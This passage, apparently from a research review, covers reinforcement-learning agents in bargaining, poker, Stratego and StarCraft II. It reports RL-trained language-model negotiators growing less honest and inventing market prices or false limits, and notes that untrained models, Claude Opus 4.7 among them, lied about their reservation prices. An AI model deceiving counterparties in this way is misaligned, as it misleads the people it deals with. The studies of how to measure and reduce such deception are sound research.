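The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer typically lost money by agreeing. A sensible buyer would have refused. The size of the price rise therefore reflects the buyer's poor bargaining as well as the seller's skill.

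### Did toughness pay against unfamiliar partners?

Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against four sellers it had not met in training. Three were the original seller with new instructions, one to beg desperately, one to insult and threaten the buyer, and one to refuse almost every offer. The fourth was GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model. The table compares the average reward of the trained buyer with that of GPT-5.4 as the buyer, over all talks, including failed ones.

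| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer earned more from every seller than the GPT-5.4 buyer did, although it closed fewer deals with some of them. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of talks, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. With the begging seller, the rates were 77% and 89%. The better terms it got more than made up for the lost deals. Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent also got better terms but fewer agreements when it negotiated with people, and it gained nothing overall.

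Against the unyielding seller, the buyer's average fell from 0.77 to 0.12, because low offers achieve little when the other side won't move. The buyer still did better than the alternatives, though there was little to gain.

The buyer stayed tough against the GPT-5.4 seller, the only seller that was a different model from the buyer's training partner. None of the three studies reports a test with human negotiators, so they don't show whether the buyer would be as tough with people.

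*Used Car Salesbots?* reports a different weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied who knew the other side's reservation price. They trained the buyer and seller separately, each in the condition where only it knew both reservation prices, and then tested them in all four conditions. The table shows the change in each agent's profit as a share of the surplus, first with GRPO and then with CISPO.

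| Who knows the other's limit | Trained buyer | Trained seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | +0.22, +0.22 | +0.37, +0.30 |
| Only the buyer | +0.34, +0.37 (as trained) | −0.06, −0.04 |
| Only the seller | +0.13, +0.10 | +0.31, +0.18 (as trained) |
| Neither side | +0.14, +0.10 | −0.10, −0.28 |

The buyer gained in every condition. The seller lost money whenever it didn't know the buyer's limit, even though the deals it closed were at higher prices. It probably kept asking for high prices without knowing how much the buyer could pay, so more talks failed. Its partner was the same untrained model throughout, so an agent can fail even with a familiar partner if it has learned to rely on information it no longer has.

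### When one model learns both roles

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against its current self. It learned to push the price down as a buyer and up as a seller, and the effect was two to three times larger when it was selling.

When the trained model played both sides, prices moved towards the seller in three of the four information conditions. The shift was largest, at 0.15 to 0.23 of the surplus, when the seller didn't know the buyer's limit. In the fourth condition, where only the seller knew both limits, the price barely changed with GRPO and moved slightly towards the buyer with CISPO.

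The pair also closed fewer deals than two untrained copies. Each deal creates the whole surplus and each failure creates none, so this reduced *total welfare*, the combined gain of buyer and seller. According to the paper's main text, joint self-play cut total welfare by up to 0.14. In the appendix, that figure is for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer, and the loss when the trained model played both sides in the same condition is 0.08. Training against itself therefore made the model more aggressive and reduced the pair's total welfare, but probably by less than 0.14.

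The researchers point out that the model didn't settle on an equal split, and nothing in the reward required it to. Bargaining, like Chicken, has several equilibria, which can include both an 80–20 split and a 50–50 split. Self-play could settle on either, depending on where it starts. Here the model may have started as a weak buyer. In one negotiation over salt, the untrained buyer opened by offering its full reservation price of $6.17, when the untrained seller was asking for only $5.50.

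In the same negotiation, the jointly trained model paid $6.50 as the buyer. It had learned to demand more as a seller but had not reliably learned to protect itself as a buyer. An AI judge also rated it a more trusting buyer after training.

### Did the models learn to lie?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty by giving GPT-5.2 the public messages and both reservation prices, and asking it to rate what each agent communicated about its own reservation price.

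| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying |
| 2 | Withholds damaging information but doesn't mislead |
| 3 | Is fairly open while pursuing its own interest |
| 4 | Helps the other side even against its own interest |

On this scale, a firm negotiator that keeps its limit private should score 2. Only scores below 2 indicate deception, so a fall from 3 to 2 means that an agent has become more discreet, not that it has started lying.

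Five models that had not trained on the game already scored well below 2. When one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, for example, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, said it couldn't sell bread for less than $2.30. Its reservation price was $1.32, and it sold the bread for $2.30.

The better-informed side's lies didn't give it an overall advantage. Standard theory predicts that this side will take most of the surplus, but in these tests it took only 28% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the uninformed side's opening demands influenced the price more than the informed side's claims did. They don't compare honest and dishonest agents in the same role, so the lies may still have helped a little.

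RL lowered the honesty scores further. The trained buyer's score fell by about 0.35 points in the condition it had trained in. The trained seller's fell by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. In joint self-play, the seller's score fell by 0.24 and 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit. Both agents that trained in a single role became tougher and less honest at the same time, although the researchers did not reward deception itself.

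The size of these drops is uncertain, because the judge may partly have treated high prices as dishonesty. In the salt negotiation, the jointly trained seller opened by asking for $7.00 and said it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties". The untrained seller used similarly bland language but asked for $5.50. The judge gave the untrained seller 2 and the trained seller 0. The paper prints only the opening messages, so the trained seller may have lied in the second round. But its first message made no claim about its costs, and it didn't know that $7.00 was more than the buyer could sensibly pay. The researchers conclude that the problem was the offers, not the language, which fits aggression better than lying.

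Another reason for caution is that a different conversation can change the honesty score by itself. When the untrained seller faced the trained buyer, the seller's score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, although its policy hadn't changed. This effect probably doesn't fully explain the larger drops.

When neither side knew the other's limit, the separately trained seller's honesty score also dropped, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO, and its profit fell too. The seller had apparently learned a general habit of being less honest because its training condition rewarded it, and kept that habit where it did not increase profit.

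The experiments used one base model, with its written reasoning switched off to save computing time. Each negotiation was independent, so an agent that lied couldn't lose the trust of a future partner. Repeated dealings might make honesty more profitable.

Hua and colleagues provide clearer examples of false statements, and these point to imitation as the source. After imitation training, the Craigslist buyer revealed its private target in 1.0% of messages, down from 52.7%, and mentioned other market prices in 29.6%, up from 3.7%. Keeping the target private is discretion, but the game supplied no information about other prices, so the model invented some of its comparisons. The researchers call this bluffing and list it as a limitation, but it is better described as attempted deception, because the buyer makes false claims about the outside world to get a lower price. RL came afterwards and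 mainly added firm language. Its reward gave the model no reason to stop inventing prices if they helped to close a good deal.

The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues also made false claims. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. After offering $10 and then $25, it offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus. The buyer could have been firm without lying by calling $30 its final offer. The paper doesn't measure how often the buyer lied, so we can't tell from this example whether RL made lying more common.

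### Changing the reward to discourage deception

Converting profits into ranks made the loss of honesty worse with one training algorithm, CISPO, but honesty also fell when profits weren't ranked. Miceli-Barone and colleagues normally ranked the profits from 16 attempts, so the best attempt counted the same whether it won by a cent or a dollar. When they used the profits themselves, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 instead of 0.36, and its profit improved by 0.33 instead of 0.37. With GRPO the difference was small, and honesty still fell by 0.30.

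Abdulhai and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by including deception in the reward. They used the same measure as in Deal or No Deal, which they call *belief misalignment*. It is based on the distance between the listener's estimated belief and the truth, added up over all the facts at issue. The score is the change in this total from start to end, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent.

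Suppose a seller is describing a small house with a garage, and the buyer starts out 50% sure that the house is large and 50% sure that it has a garage. The total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the seller falsely says that the house is large, and the buyer becomes 90% sure of it, the total rises to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which reveals the lie. If the seller also truthfully mentions the garage, and the buyer becomes 90% sure of that too, the total falls back to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and no longer reveals the lie.

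Despite this weakness, the measure matched human ratings better than the alternatives did. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.58 with a language model's direct ratings of how deceptive each message was. The honesty scale in *Used Car Salesbots?* is closer to direct rating, although it uses a newer judge and more specific instructions.

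The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. They rescaled belief misalignment to run from 0 to 1 and tried several rewards and training methods.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
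| RL for task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| RL for task success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| RL for low misalignment (best result) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best result, 0.11, is 77.6% below the score of the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance. Imitating filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

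The experiment doesn't show how much a successful negotiator would lose by being honest. RL for task success lowered the task reward, so the study has no model that became more persuasive through RL and could then be made honest. The best model was also tested on the same measure it had been trained to improve, which makes a good score easier to achieve. In addition, the seller was describing a house rather than negotiating its price.

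Price negotiations would make the measure harder to use. In the rice example, a seller that refuses $1.40 without explanation may lead the buyer to believe, wrongly, that its limit is above $1.40, although the seller has said nothing false. A penalty on belief misalignment could therefore punish firmness as well as lying. A penalty on false statements alone would leave the seller free to refuse, but it would miss true statements that mislead.

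## Bluffing learned through self-play in games of hidden information

A bargaining agent can get good terms without misleading anyone, but if a poker player never bluffs, opponents can simply fold to every bet unless they hold a very strong hand. Programs that learned poker and the board game Stratego by playing themselves, with no human games to copy, therefore learned to bluff. A small betting game shows how often a good player should bluff and how such a bluff differs from a lie.

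### How often to bluff

In a simple model of the last round of betting, two players compete for a *pot* of 1, the money they have already put in. One player, the bettor, can *check* (bet nothing) or bet 1. After a check, the players compare hands and the better hand wins the pot. After a bet, the other player, the caller, can *fold* and give up the pot, or *call* by also putting in 1, and then they compare hands.

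The bettor holds one of six equally likely hands. Two beat the caller's hand and four lose to it. The bettor knows whether its hand wins, but the caller knows only the odds. The bettor should always bet a winning hand, since betting it never earns less than checking and earns more if the caller calls. The harder decision is how often to bet a losing hand.

Suppose a share b of bets are bluffs. A call wins 2 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 1 against a winning hand, so it averages 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, while folding earns 0. The caller should always call if more than a third of bets are bluffs and always fold if fewer are. At exactly a third, calling and folding have the same average payoff. The bettor reaches that rate by betting both winning hands and bluffing with one losing hand in four.

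Suppose the caller calls with probability c. A bluff wins the pot of 1 if the caller folds and loses the bet of 1 if the caller calls, so it earns 1 − 2c on average. Checking a losing hand earns 0. The bettor is therefore indifferent between bluffing and checking a losing hand when the caller calls half the time. These two rates form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The table shows the bettor's average winnings per hand. The caller gets whatever remains of the pot of 1.

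| Losing hands the bettor bluffs with | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One in four | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A bettor who never bluffs drops from 0.50 to 0.33 once the caller notices and starts folding. If the caller always calls, the bettor can stop bluffing and take 0.67. But a bettor loses nothing by never bluffing against a caller who always calls half the time, so an agent trained against that fixed partner would have no reason to learn to bluff. An agent trained against a partner that always folds would learn to bluff with every weak hand. The pressure to bluff in one of every three bets comes from an opponent that adjusts.

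The bluffs themselves earn nothing at the equilibrium, because they win and lose equally often. But they stop the caller from folding safely, which raises a winning hand's average earnings from 1 to 1.5.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation, round by round

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which plays two-player poker, and later Pluribus, which plays six-player poker. Both programs learned their basic strategies with versions of *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) describes the method. At each decision point, the program keeps a running total, called *regret*, for every action. After each round of self-play, it adds to each total what that action would have earned, minus what the program's current mix of actions earned on average. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to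 their regrets, treating negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it chooses at random.

The small betting game illustrates the method. For simplicity, this example assumes that the bettor always bets its winning hands. Adding up results over all six hands weights each decision according to how often the cards and the other player's strategy lead to it.

1. In round 1, both players choose at random, so the caller faces two winning hands and, on average, two bluffs. Calling every time would earn 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2 and folding would earn 0, so the caller's even mix earned 1. Its regret is now +1 for calling and −1 for folding. Bluffing broke even, so the bettor's regrets stay at zero.
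2. In round 2, the caller calls every bet, because only calling has positive regret. Bluffing with all four losing hands would lose 4, checking them would earn 0, and the bettor's even mix lost 2. The bettor's regret is now −2 for bluffing and +2 for checking.
3. In round 3, the bettor stops bluffing. The caller keeps calling and loses 2 to the winning hands. Folding would have saved that money, so its regret starts to rise.

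Continuing the same arithmetic gives these strategies:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6–8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing hands bluffed | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Bets called | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither player settles on a fixed strategy. The caller stops calling because the bettor has stopped bluffing, and the bettor then starts bluffing again in response. But over these ten rounds, the bettor bluffed with 25% of its losing hands on average, which is the equilibrium rate, and the caller called 40% of bets, compared with an equilibrium rate of 50%.

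The result is this close to equilibrium after ten rounds partly by luck, but in the long run CFR's average strategy is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. It converges because each player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so neither could have done noticeably better by repeating any one strategy against the other's average play. The program therefore uses the average strategy, not the latest one.

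"Counterfactual" refers to the untried actions. The program can work out what they would have earned because it plays both sides and can look up how its copy would have responded.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the version of poker that Libratus plays, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a table with an entry for each. Brown and Sandholm grouped similar hands and bet sizes, ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on the smaller game, and had Libratus compute a more detailed strategy for the situations it reached during play.

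Planning during play could easily spoil the balance between bluffs and strong bets. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains how Pluribus avoids this. Before each decision, it calculates how it would act with every possible hand, balances its strategy across all of them, and then plays the action for its actual hand.

### Why plain self-play can cycle, and what DeepNash does about it

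The players in the table go round in circles for the same reason as the rock-paper-scissors agent described earlier: each keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy. CFR solves this by averaging, which is awkward for a neural network. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers must either store every past version or train another network to approximate the average, which introduces errors. Training against a league of opponents, as AlphaStar did, is another remedy. Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind instead changed the learning process so that the latest policy itself settles down. They used their method, *regularised Nash dynamics*, to train DeepNash, a Stratego program. It repeats three steps:

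1. Change the reward. The agent starts with a reference policy. Whenever it plays an action, it loses η × log(p/p₀), where p is the action's probability under its current policy, p₀ is the probability under the reference policy, and η is a fixed number that sets the size of the penalty. Its opponent gains the same amount. Actions that the agent plays more often than the reference does therefore become less attractive.
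2. Let both players learn. The probability of an action changes at a rate of p × (Q − Q̄), where Q is the action's expected reward and Q̄ is the average over all actions. With the changed reward, these updates provably lead to a single resting point.
3. Make that resting point the new reference policy and start again. The successive resting points converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

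Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so at equilibrium both show heads half the time. With η at 0.2 and a reference policy of 99.9% heads, the first pass ended with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Solving the same equations again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third pass gives about 48% and 50%.

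Some agents trained by plain self-play avoid getting stuck in a cycle. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information, using a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A form of averaging helped here too, since the agent played better with a moving average of its network's parameters than with the latest ones.

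### Poker matches against professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professional specialists in two-player poker. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the rest divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. Libratus won 14.7 *big blinds* per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet, $100 in this match) and beat all four individually. A result like this would be very unlikely by luck (p = 0.0002). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts Libratus's total lead at $1,766,250 in chips.

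Libratus often bet far more than the pot. Dharna and colleagues note that such "overbets" were not part of top-level human play at the time. Jason Les, one of the four professionals, told GeekWire that Libratus made bets of "250 percent, 500 percent".

The small game suggests why these bets work. If the bettor bets B into a pot of 1, the equilibrium share of bluffs is B/(1 + 2B), and the caller calls with probability 1/(1 + B). With a bet of five times the pot, 45% of bets are bluffs, the caller calls one time in six, and a winning hand earns 1.83 on average, compared with 1.5 for a pot-sized bet. Real poker is more complicated because the bettor can rarely be certain of having the better hand.

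Pluribus plays poker against several opponents at once. In games with more than two players, CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy can still lose. Brown and Sandholm therefore relied on testing Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the first experiment, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who shared $50,000 according to their results. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

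In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5, though Ferguson's loss alone was not statistically significant. The announcement by Facebook (2019), which collaborated on Pluribus, adds a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the world's best at this form of poker. He lost only 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0. These results are much weaker evidence than those for Libratus. Pluribus was probably better than the professionals as a group, but this test can't show that it was better than Loeliger.

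Carnegie Mellon University published a video in which Pluribus makes what the caption calls "a massive bluff" against professionals and wins. The professionals had expected a strong player to make bluffs like this. Elias said the program's main strength was its ability to consistently mix strategies at random, which most people can't do.

### Stratego from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually wins. The main exception is the Spy, a weak piece that can capture the highest-ranked piece, the 10, by attacking it.

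In one game against a person, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, a low-ranked piece, to chase the opponent's 8, as a player would with the 10. The opponent led the Scout towards their Spy and attacked it with the Spy, which they lost. DeepNash also moved its hidden 10 as though it were a weak piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

DeepNash played 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022, won 42, and reached third place in the site's rankings. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this record overstates DeepNash's strength, because most strong players had already left Gravon and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a bot, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but DeepNash's results at a demonstration during the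 2023 world championship support their argument. It won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

Ataraxos is the strongest Stratego program so far. In 2025 it played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who received a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could try to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against people attending that year's world championship.

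The researchers also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, in which each player has eight pieces and bluffing matters more. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players. In the closest, it had 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws against Niemeijer. The version with search then beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws.

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned only from self-play. It prevents cycles differently, by combining large updates with a strong push towards random play early in training and gradually reducing both. When the researchers reduced the push too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with the researchers' estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

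Ataraxos also plans during play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program simulates how the game might continue, using its own policy for both players. A penalty keeps the chosen move close to that policy. When the researchers removed the penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved without planning. They attribute the drop to the planner exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. The Deal or No Deal planner had a similar problem when it exploited its model of people.

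Human players found Ataraxos's pieces hard to identify from their movements. It used some common bluffs less than people do, but made others that people consider too risky. These are impressions, not counts of bluffs, but they suggest that self-play produced a different mix of bluffs from the one people use.

### Does learning to bluff make an agent deceptive?

Through self-play, these agents learn to win partly by making weak positions look strong. Perolat and colleagues are cautious about calling this "deception" and say they use such words because a human observer might naturally describe the moves that way.

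In the small game, the caller knows the bettor's policy, including that one bet in three is a bluff. Before any bet, it puts the chance that the bettor has a winning hand at one in three, and a bet raises this to two in three. If the bettor is bluffing, this moves the caller's belief away from the truth, so the bet would count as deceptive on the measure that Abdulhai and colleagues applied to conversations. But if the bettor has a winning hand, the same bet moves the belief towards the truth, and after a check the caller can be certain that the bettor has a losing hand. Averaged over all six hands, the bettor's policy informs the caller more than it misleads, reducing the distance between the caller's belief and the truth from 0.44 to 0.22.

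At the poker equilibrium, the bluffs also don't depend on the caller making a mistake, because the caller could know the bettor's exact strategy and still do no better. A liar in a negotiation, by contrast, usually gains because the listener believes the lie. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown accordingly describes Pluribus's bluffing as part of an unpredictable strategy.

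An agent also doesn't need a model of the other player's beliefs to learn how often to bluff. The CFR calculation above used only payoffs and running totals. DeepNash had no explicit model of its opponent, although its network might have learned something equivalent. Pluribus comes closer to modeling beliefs, because it calculates the odds that a well-informed opponent would assign to each of its possible hands. But it uses these odds to stay balanced against any opponent, and it doesn't adapt to a particular opponent's mistakes.

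The opposing argument is that real opponents do not play at equilibrium, so a bluff can mislead them. The person who lost the Spy to DeepNash's Scout had acted on a false belief. Whatever happened inside the network, training had rewarded moves that create such beliefs in people. Training had also rewarded hiding information, as Ataraxos's unreadable movements show. On this view, an agent that has learned to time its bluffs and disguise its strong pieces has learned to mislead others, a skill that could be useful outside the game.

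The matches are good evidence that self-play can produce skill at bluffing, but weak evidence that it produces a tendency to bluff where others expect honesty. Both players had agreed to a game that allows bluffing, and the agents could send signals only through their moves. Misleading statements, such as those CICERO made to other Diplomacy players, break an expectation of honesty that doesn't apply to a poker bet.

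Researchers could test for deceptiveness by moving a trained agent to a game where bluffing no longer helps it and checking whether it still bluffs. The seller trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues stayed less honest even when dishonesty brought no profit. A similar result for a poker or Stratego agent would be much stronger evidence of deceptiveness than any number of successful bluffs.

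## AlphaStar's league and its exploiter agents

In StarCraft II, as in poker and Stratego, players can't see everything their opponent has. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings, all in real time. An agent chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and learns whether it has won only after thousands of steps.

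*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar. To prevent self-play from cycling through the same strategies, the team used a league that included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. DeepNash later used regularised Nash dynamics for the same purpose.

### Cycles and forgetting

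No army in StarCraft II is best against every other army. DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, compares the Void Ray, Stalker and Immortal units to rock, paper and scissors. An agent trained by plain self-play, against a copy of itself, can therefore cycle between them. It may also forget how to counter Void Rays once its copy stops building them, because it gets no more practice against them and later updates can erase what it had learned.

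Self-play also tends to narrow the range of strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries flying units, it handles them badly and loses, so RL makes it less likely to try them again, even if they would work well with practice.

The researchers used human play to counter this. They first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network could take a summary of the strategy in one human game as input, including the first 20 units and buildings. During RL, the main agents sometimes received a randomly chosen summary and earned extra reward for following it. All agents received a penalty for deviating from the imitation network's choices.

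### The three roles

Every agent in the league started from the imitation network and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The roles differed in whom the agent played, when the training program saved a frozen copy of it in the league, and whether the program then reset the agent to the imitation network.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents, or sometimes their older versions if it wins less than 20% of games | All frozen players |
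| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Resets | Never | After every copy | After one copy in four, at random |

StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. They trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Only the main agents later played against people.

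Each reset returns an exploiter to a starting point that still contains many human strategies, so its next attack may differ from its last. A frozen copy of the exploiter from before the reset stays in the league, and the main agents keep playing against it.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The older remedy for cycles, *fictitious self-play*, trains an agent against all past players equally often. In a large league, this wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* chooses harder opponents more often. If x is the agent's win rate against a frozen opponent B, the probability of playing B is

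P(B) = (1 − x)ᵖ ÷ the sum of the same expression over all frozen opponents.

The exponent p is a positive number that the designers choose. A higher p means the agent plays more of its games against its hardest opponents. The table gives a worked example for a league of three opponents with p = 2.

| Agent's win rate | Weight, (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
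| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The last column shows a second weighting, which favours opponents about as strong as the agent. An agent learns little from losing nearly every game, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use this weighting.

The first weighting matters most when a dangerous strategy is rare. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against 99 opponents but only 20% against one exploiter. If it plays them all equally often, it meets the exploiter in 1% of games, and the weakness lowers its average win rate by less than one percentage point, so RL on the average result would do little to fix it. With p = 2, 39% of its games are against the exploiter until it learns to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from the best average result towards the best worst-case result.

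### The 2019 experiments

The researchers ran smaller experiments, with only Protoss agents on one map, to find out which parts of the method mattered. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters. Elo measures playing strength, and the last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
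|---|---|---|
| Latest copy (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some of its predecessors. Training only against past versions reduced this forgetting but produced a much weaker agent. An even mixture of the two avoided both problems.

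Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. This comparison may slightly overstate the exploiters' benefit. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so an agent that had trained with exploiters was better prepared for the test.

Human data made an even larger difference. RL without it reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network raised this to 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Exploiters alone can't explain AlphaStar's range of strategies, since the agents started with human strategies and had an incentive to keep using them.

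Among the Protoss players in the full league, the researchers counted rock-paper-scissors loops in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million loops included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 contained only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while the exploiters' strategies remained easy for some other player to beat.

AlphaStar then played people anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The imitation network's average rating was higher than that of 84% of ranked players. After league training, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of them and reached Grandmaster, the highest division, with all three races. In its last 30 games with each race, it won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg.

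These results show that AlphaStar could beat strong players it had not trained with. But its opponents didn't know they were facing the same program, so they had no reason to search for its weaknesses. The same was true of DeepNash's opponents on Gravon. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation in repeated play.

### Early all-in attacks and the answers to them

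StarCraft players use "cheese" to mean a risky surprise attack, usually early in the game. In a *cannon rush*, for example, a Protoss player builds cannons beside the opponent's base in the first few minutes. An *all-in* commits nearly everything to one attack. It often wins against an unprepared opponent, but if it fails, the attacker is too far behind to recover.

The league's rules favour such attacks among exploiters. A main exploiter has limited training time and plays only the main agents, so it can succeed by perfecting one attack they can't yet stop, even if any other player would defeat it easily. The main agents must learn to survive the attack without losing their ability to beat everyone else.

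All three roles received the same reward for winning, so much of the difference between a specialist attacker and an all-round player comes from the choice of opponents and the resets. StarCraft II is zero-sum, so an attack can't leave both sides worse off and isn't aggression in the sense used earlier. An all-in attack is closer to commitment, because the attacker gives up its alternatives and the defender has to adapt. The league offered no reward for cooperation, unlike the varied populations that researchers use in mixed-motive games.

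Vinyals and colleagues report that exploiters quickly found "specialist strategies", but they don't describe how the main agents answered particular rushes. Their best evidence is that the main agents improved over training against 17 test strategies, including a cannon rush, played by agents that had trained outside the league.

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail about a smaller league built at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. All the league's agents played Zerg. When an exploiter rushed with Zerglings and Banelings, two fast units that take few resources to build, the main agent defended itself with the same units. It countered flying Mutalisks with Hydralisks, which can shoot at aircraft, and Lurkers, which attack from underground, with Overseers, which can detect them.

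The league doesn't fully explain the last two answers, because Han and colleagues had written rules that pushed the agent towards them during training. They mention no such rule for the rush, so that answer is better evidence of what the agent learned from the league.

In one case, the main agent learned too specific a lesson. One strong exploiter would wall off its base and then quickly build Mutalisks. For a time, the main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw a wall, before it had seen any sign of flying units. This would waste resources against an opponent who built a wall for some other reason.

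AlphaStar itself remained vulnerable to early attacks by human players, despite its success against rushes by artificial agents. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues, also from Tencent, examined the replays DeepMind had published and found Grandmaster players who beat AlphaStar easily with a cannon rush. They suggest it was vulnerable because it rarely scouted. Han and colleagues describe another game in which AlphaStar ignored a worker hidden near its base and then lost to an early attack with workers and defensive structures.

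### Did the exploiters run out of weaknesses to find?

AlphaStar's main exploiters performed worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters had become too weak to find the remaining faults.

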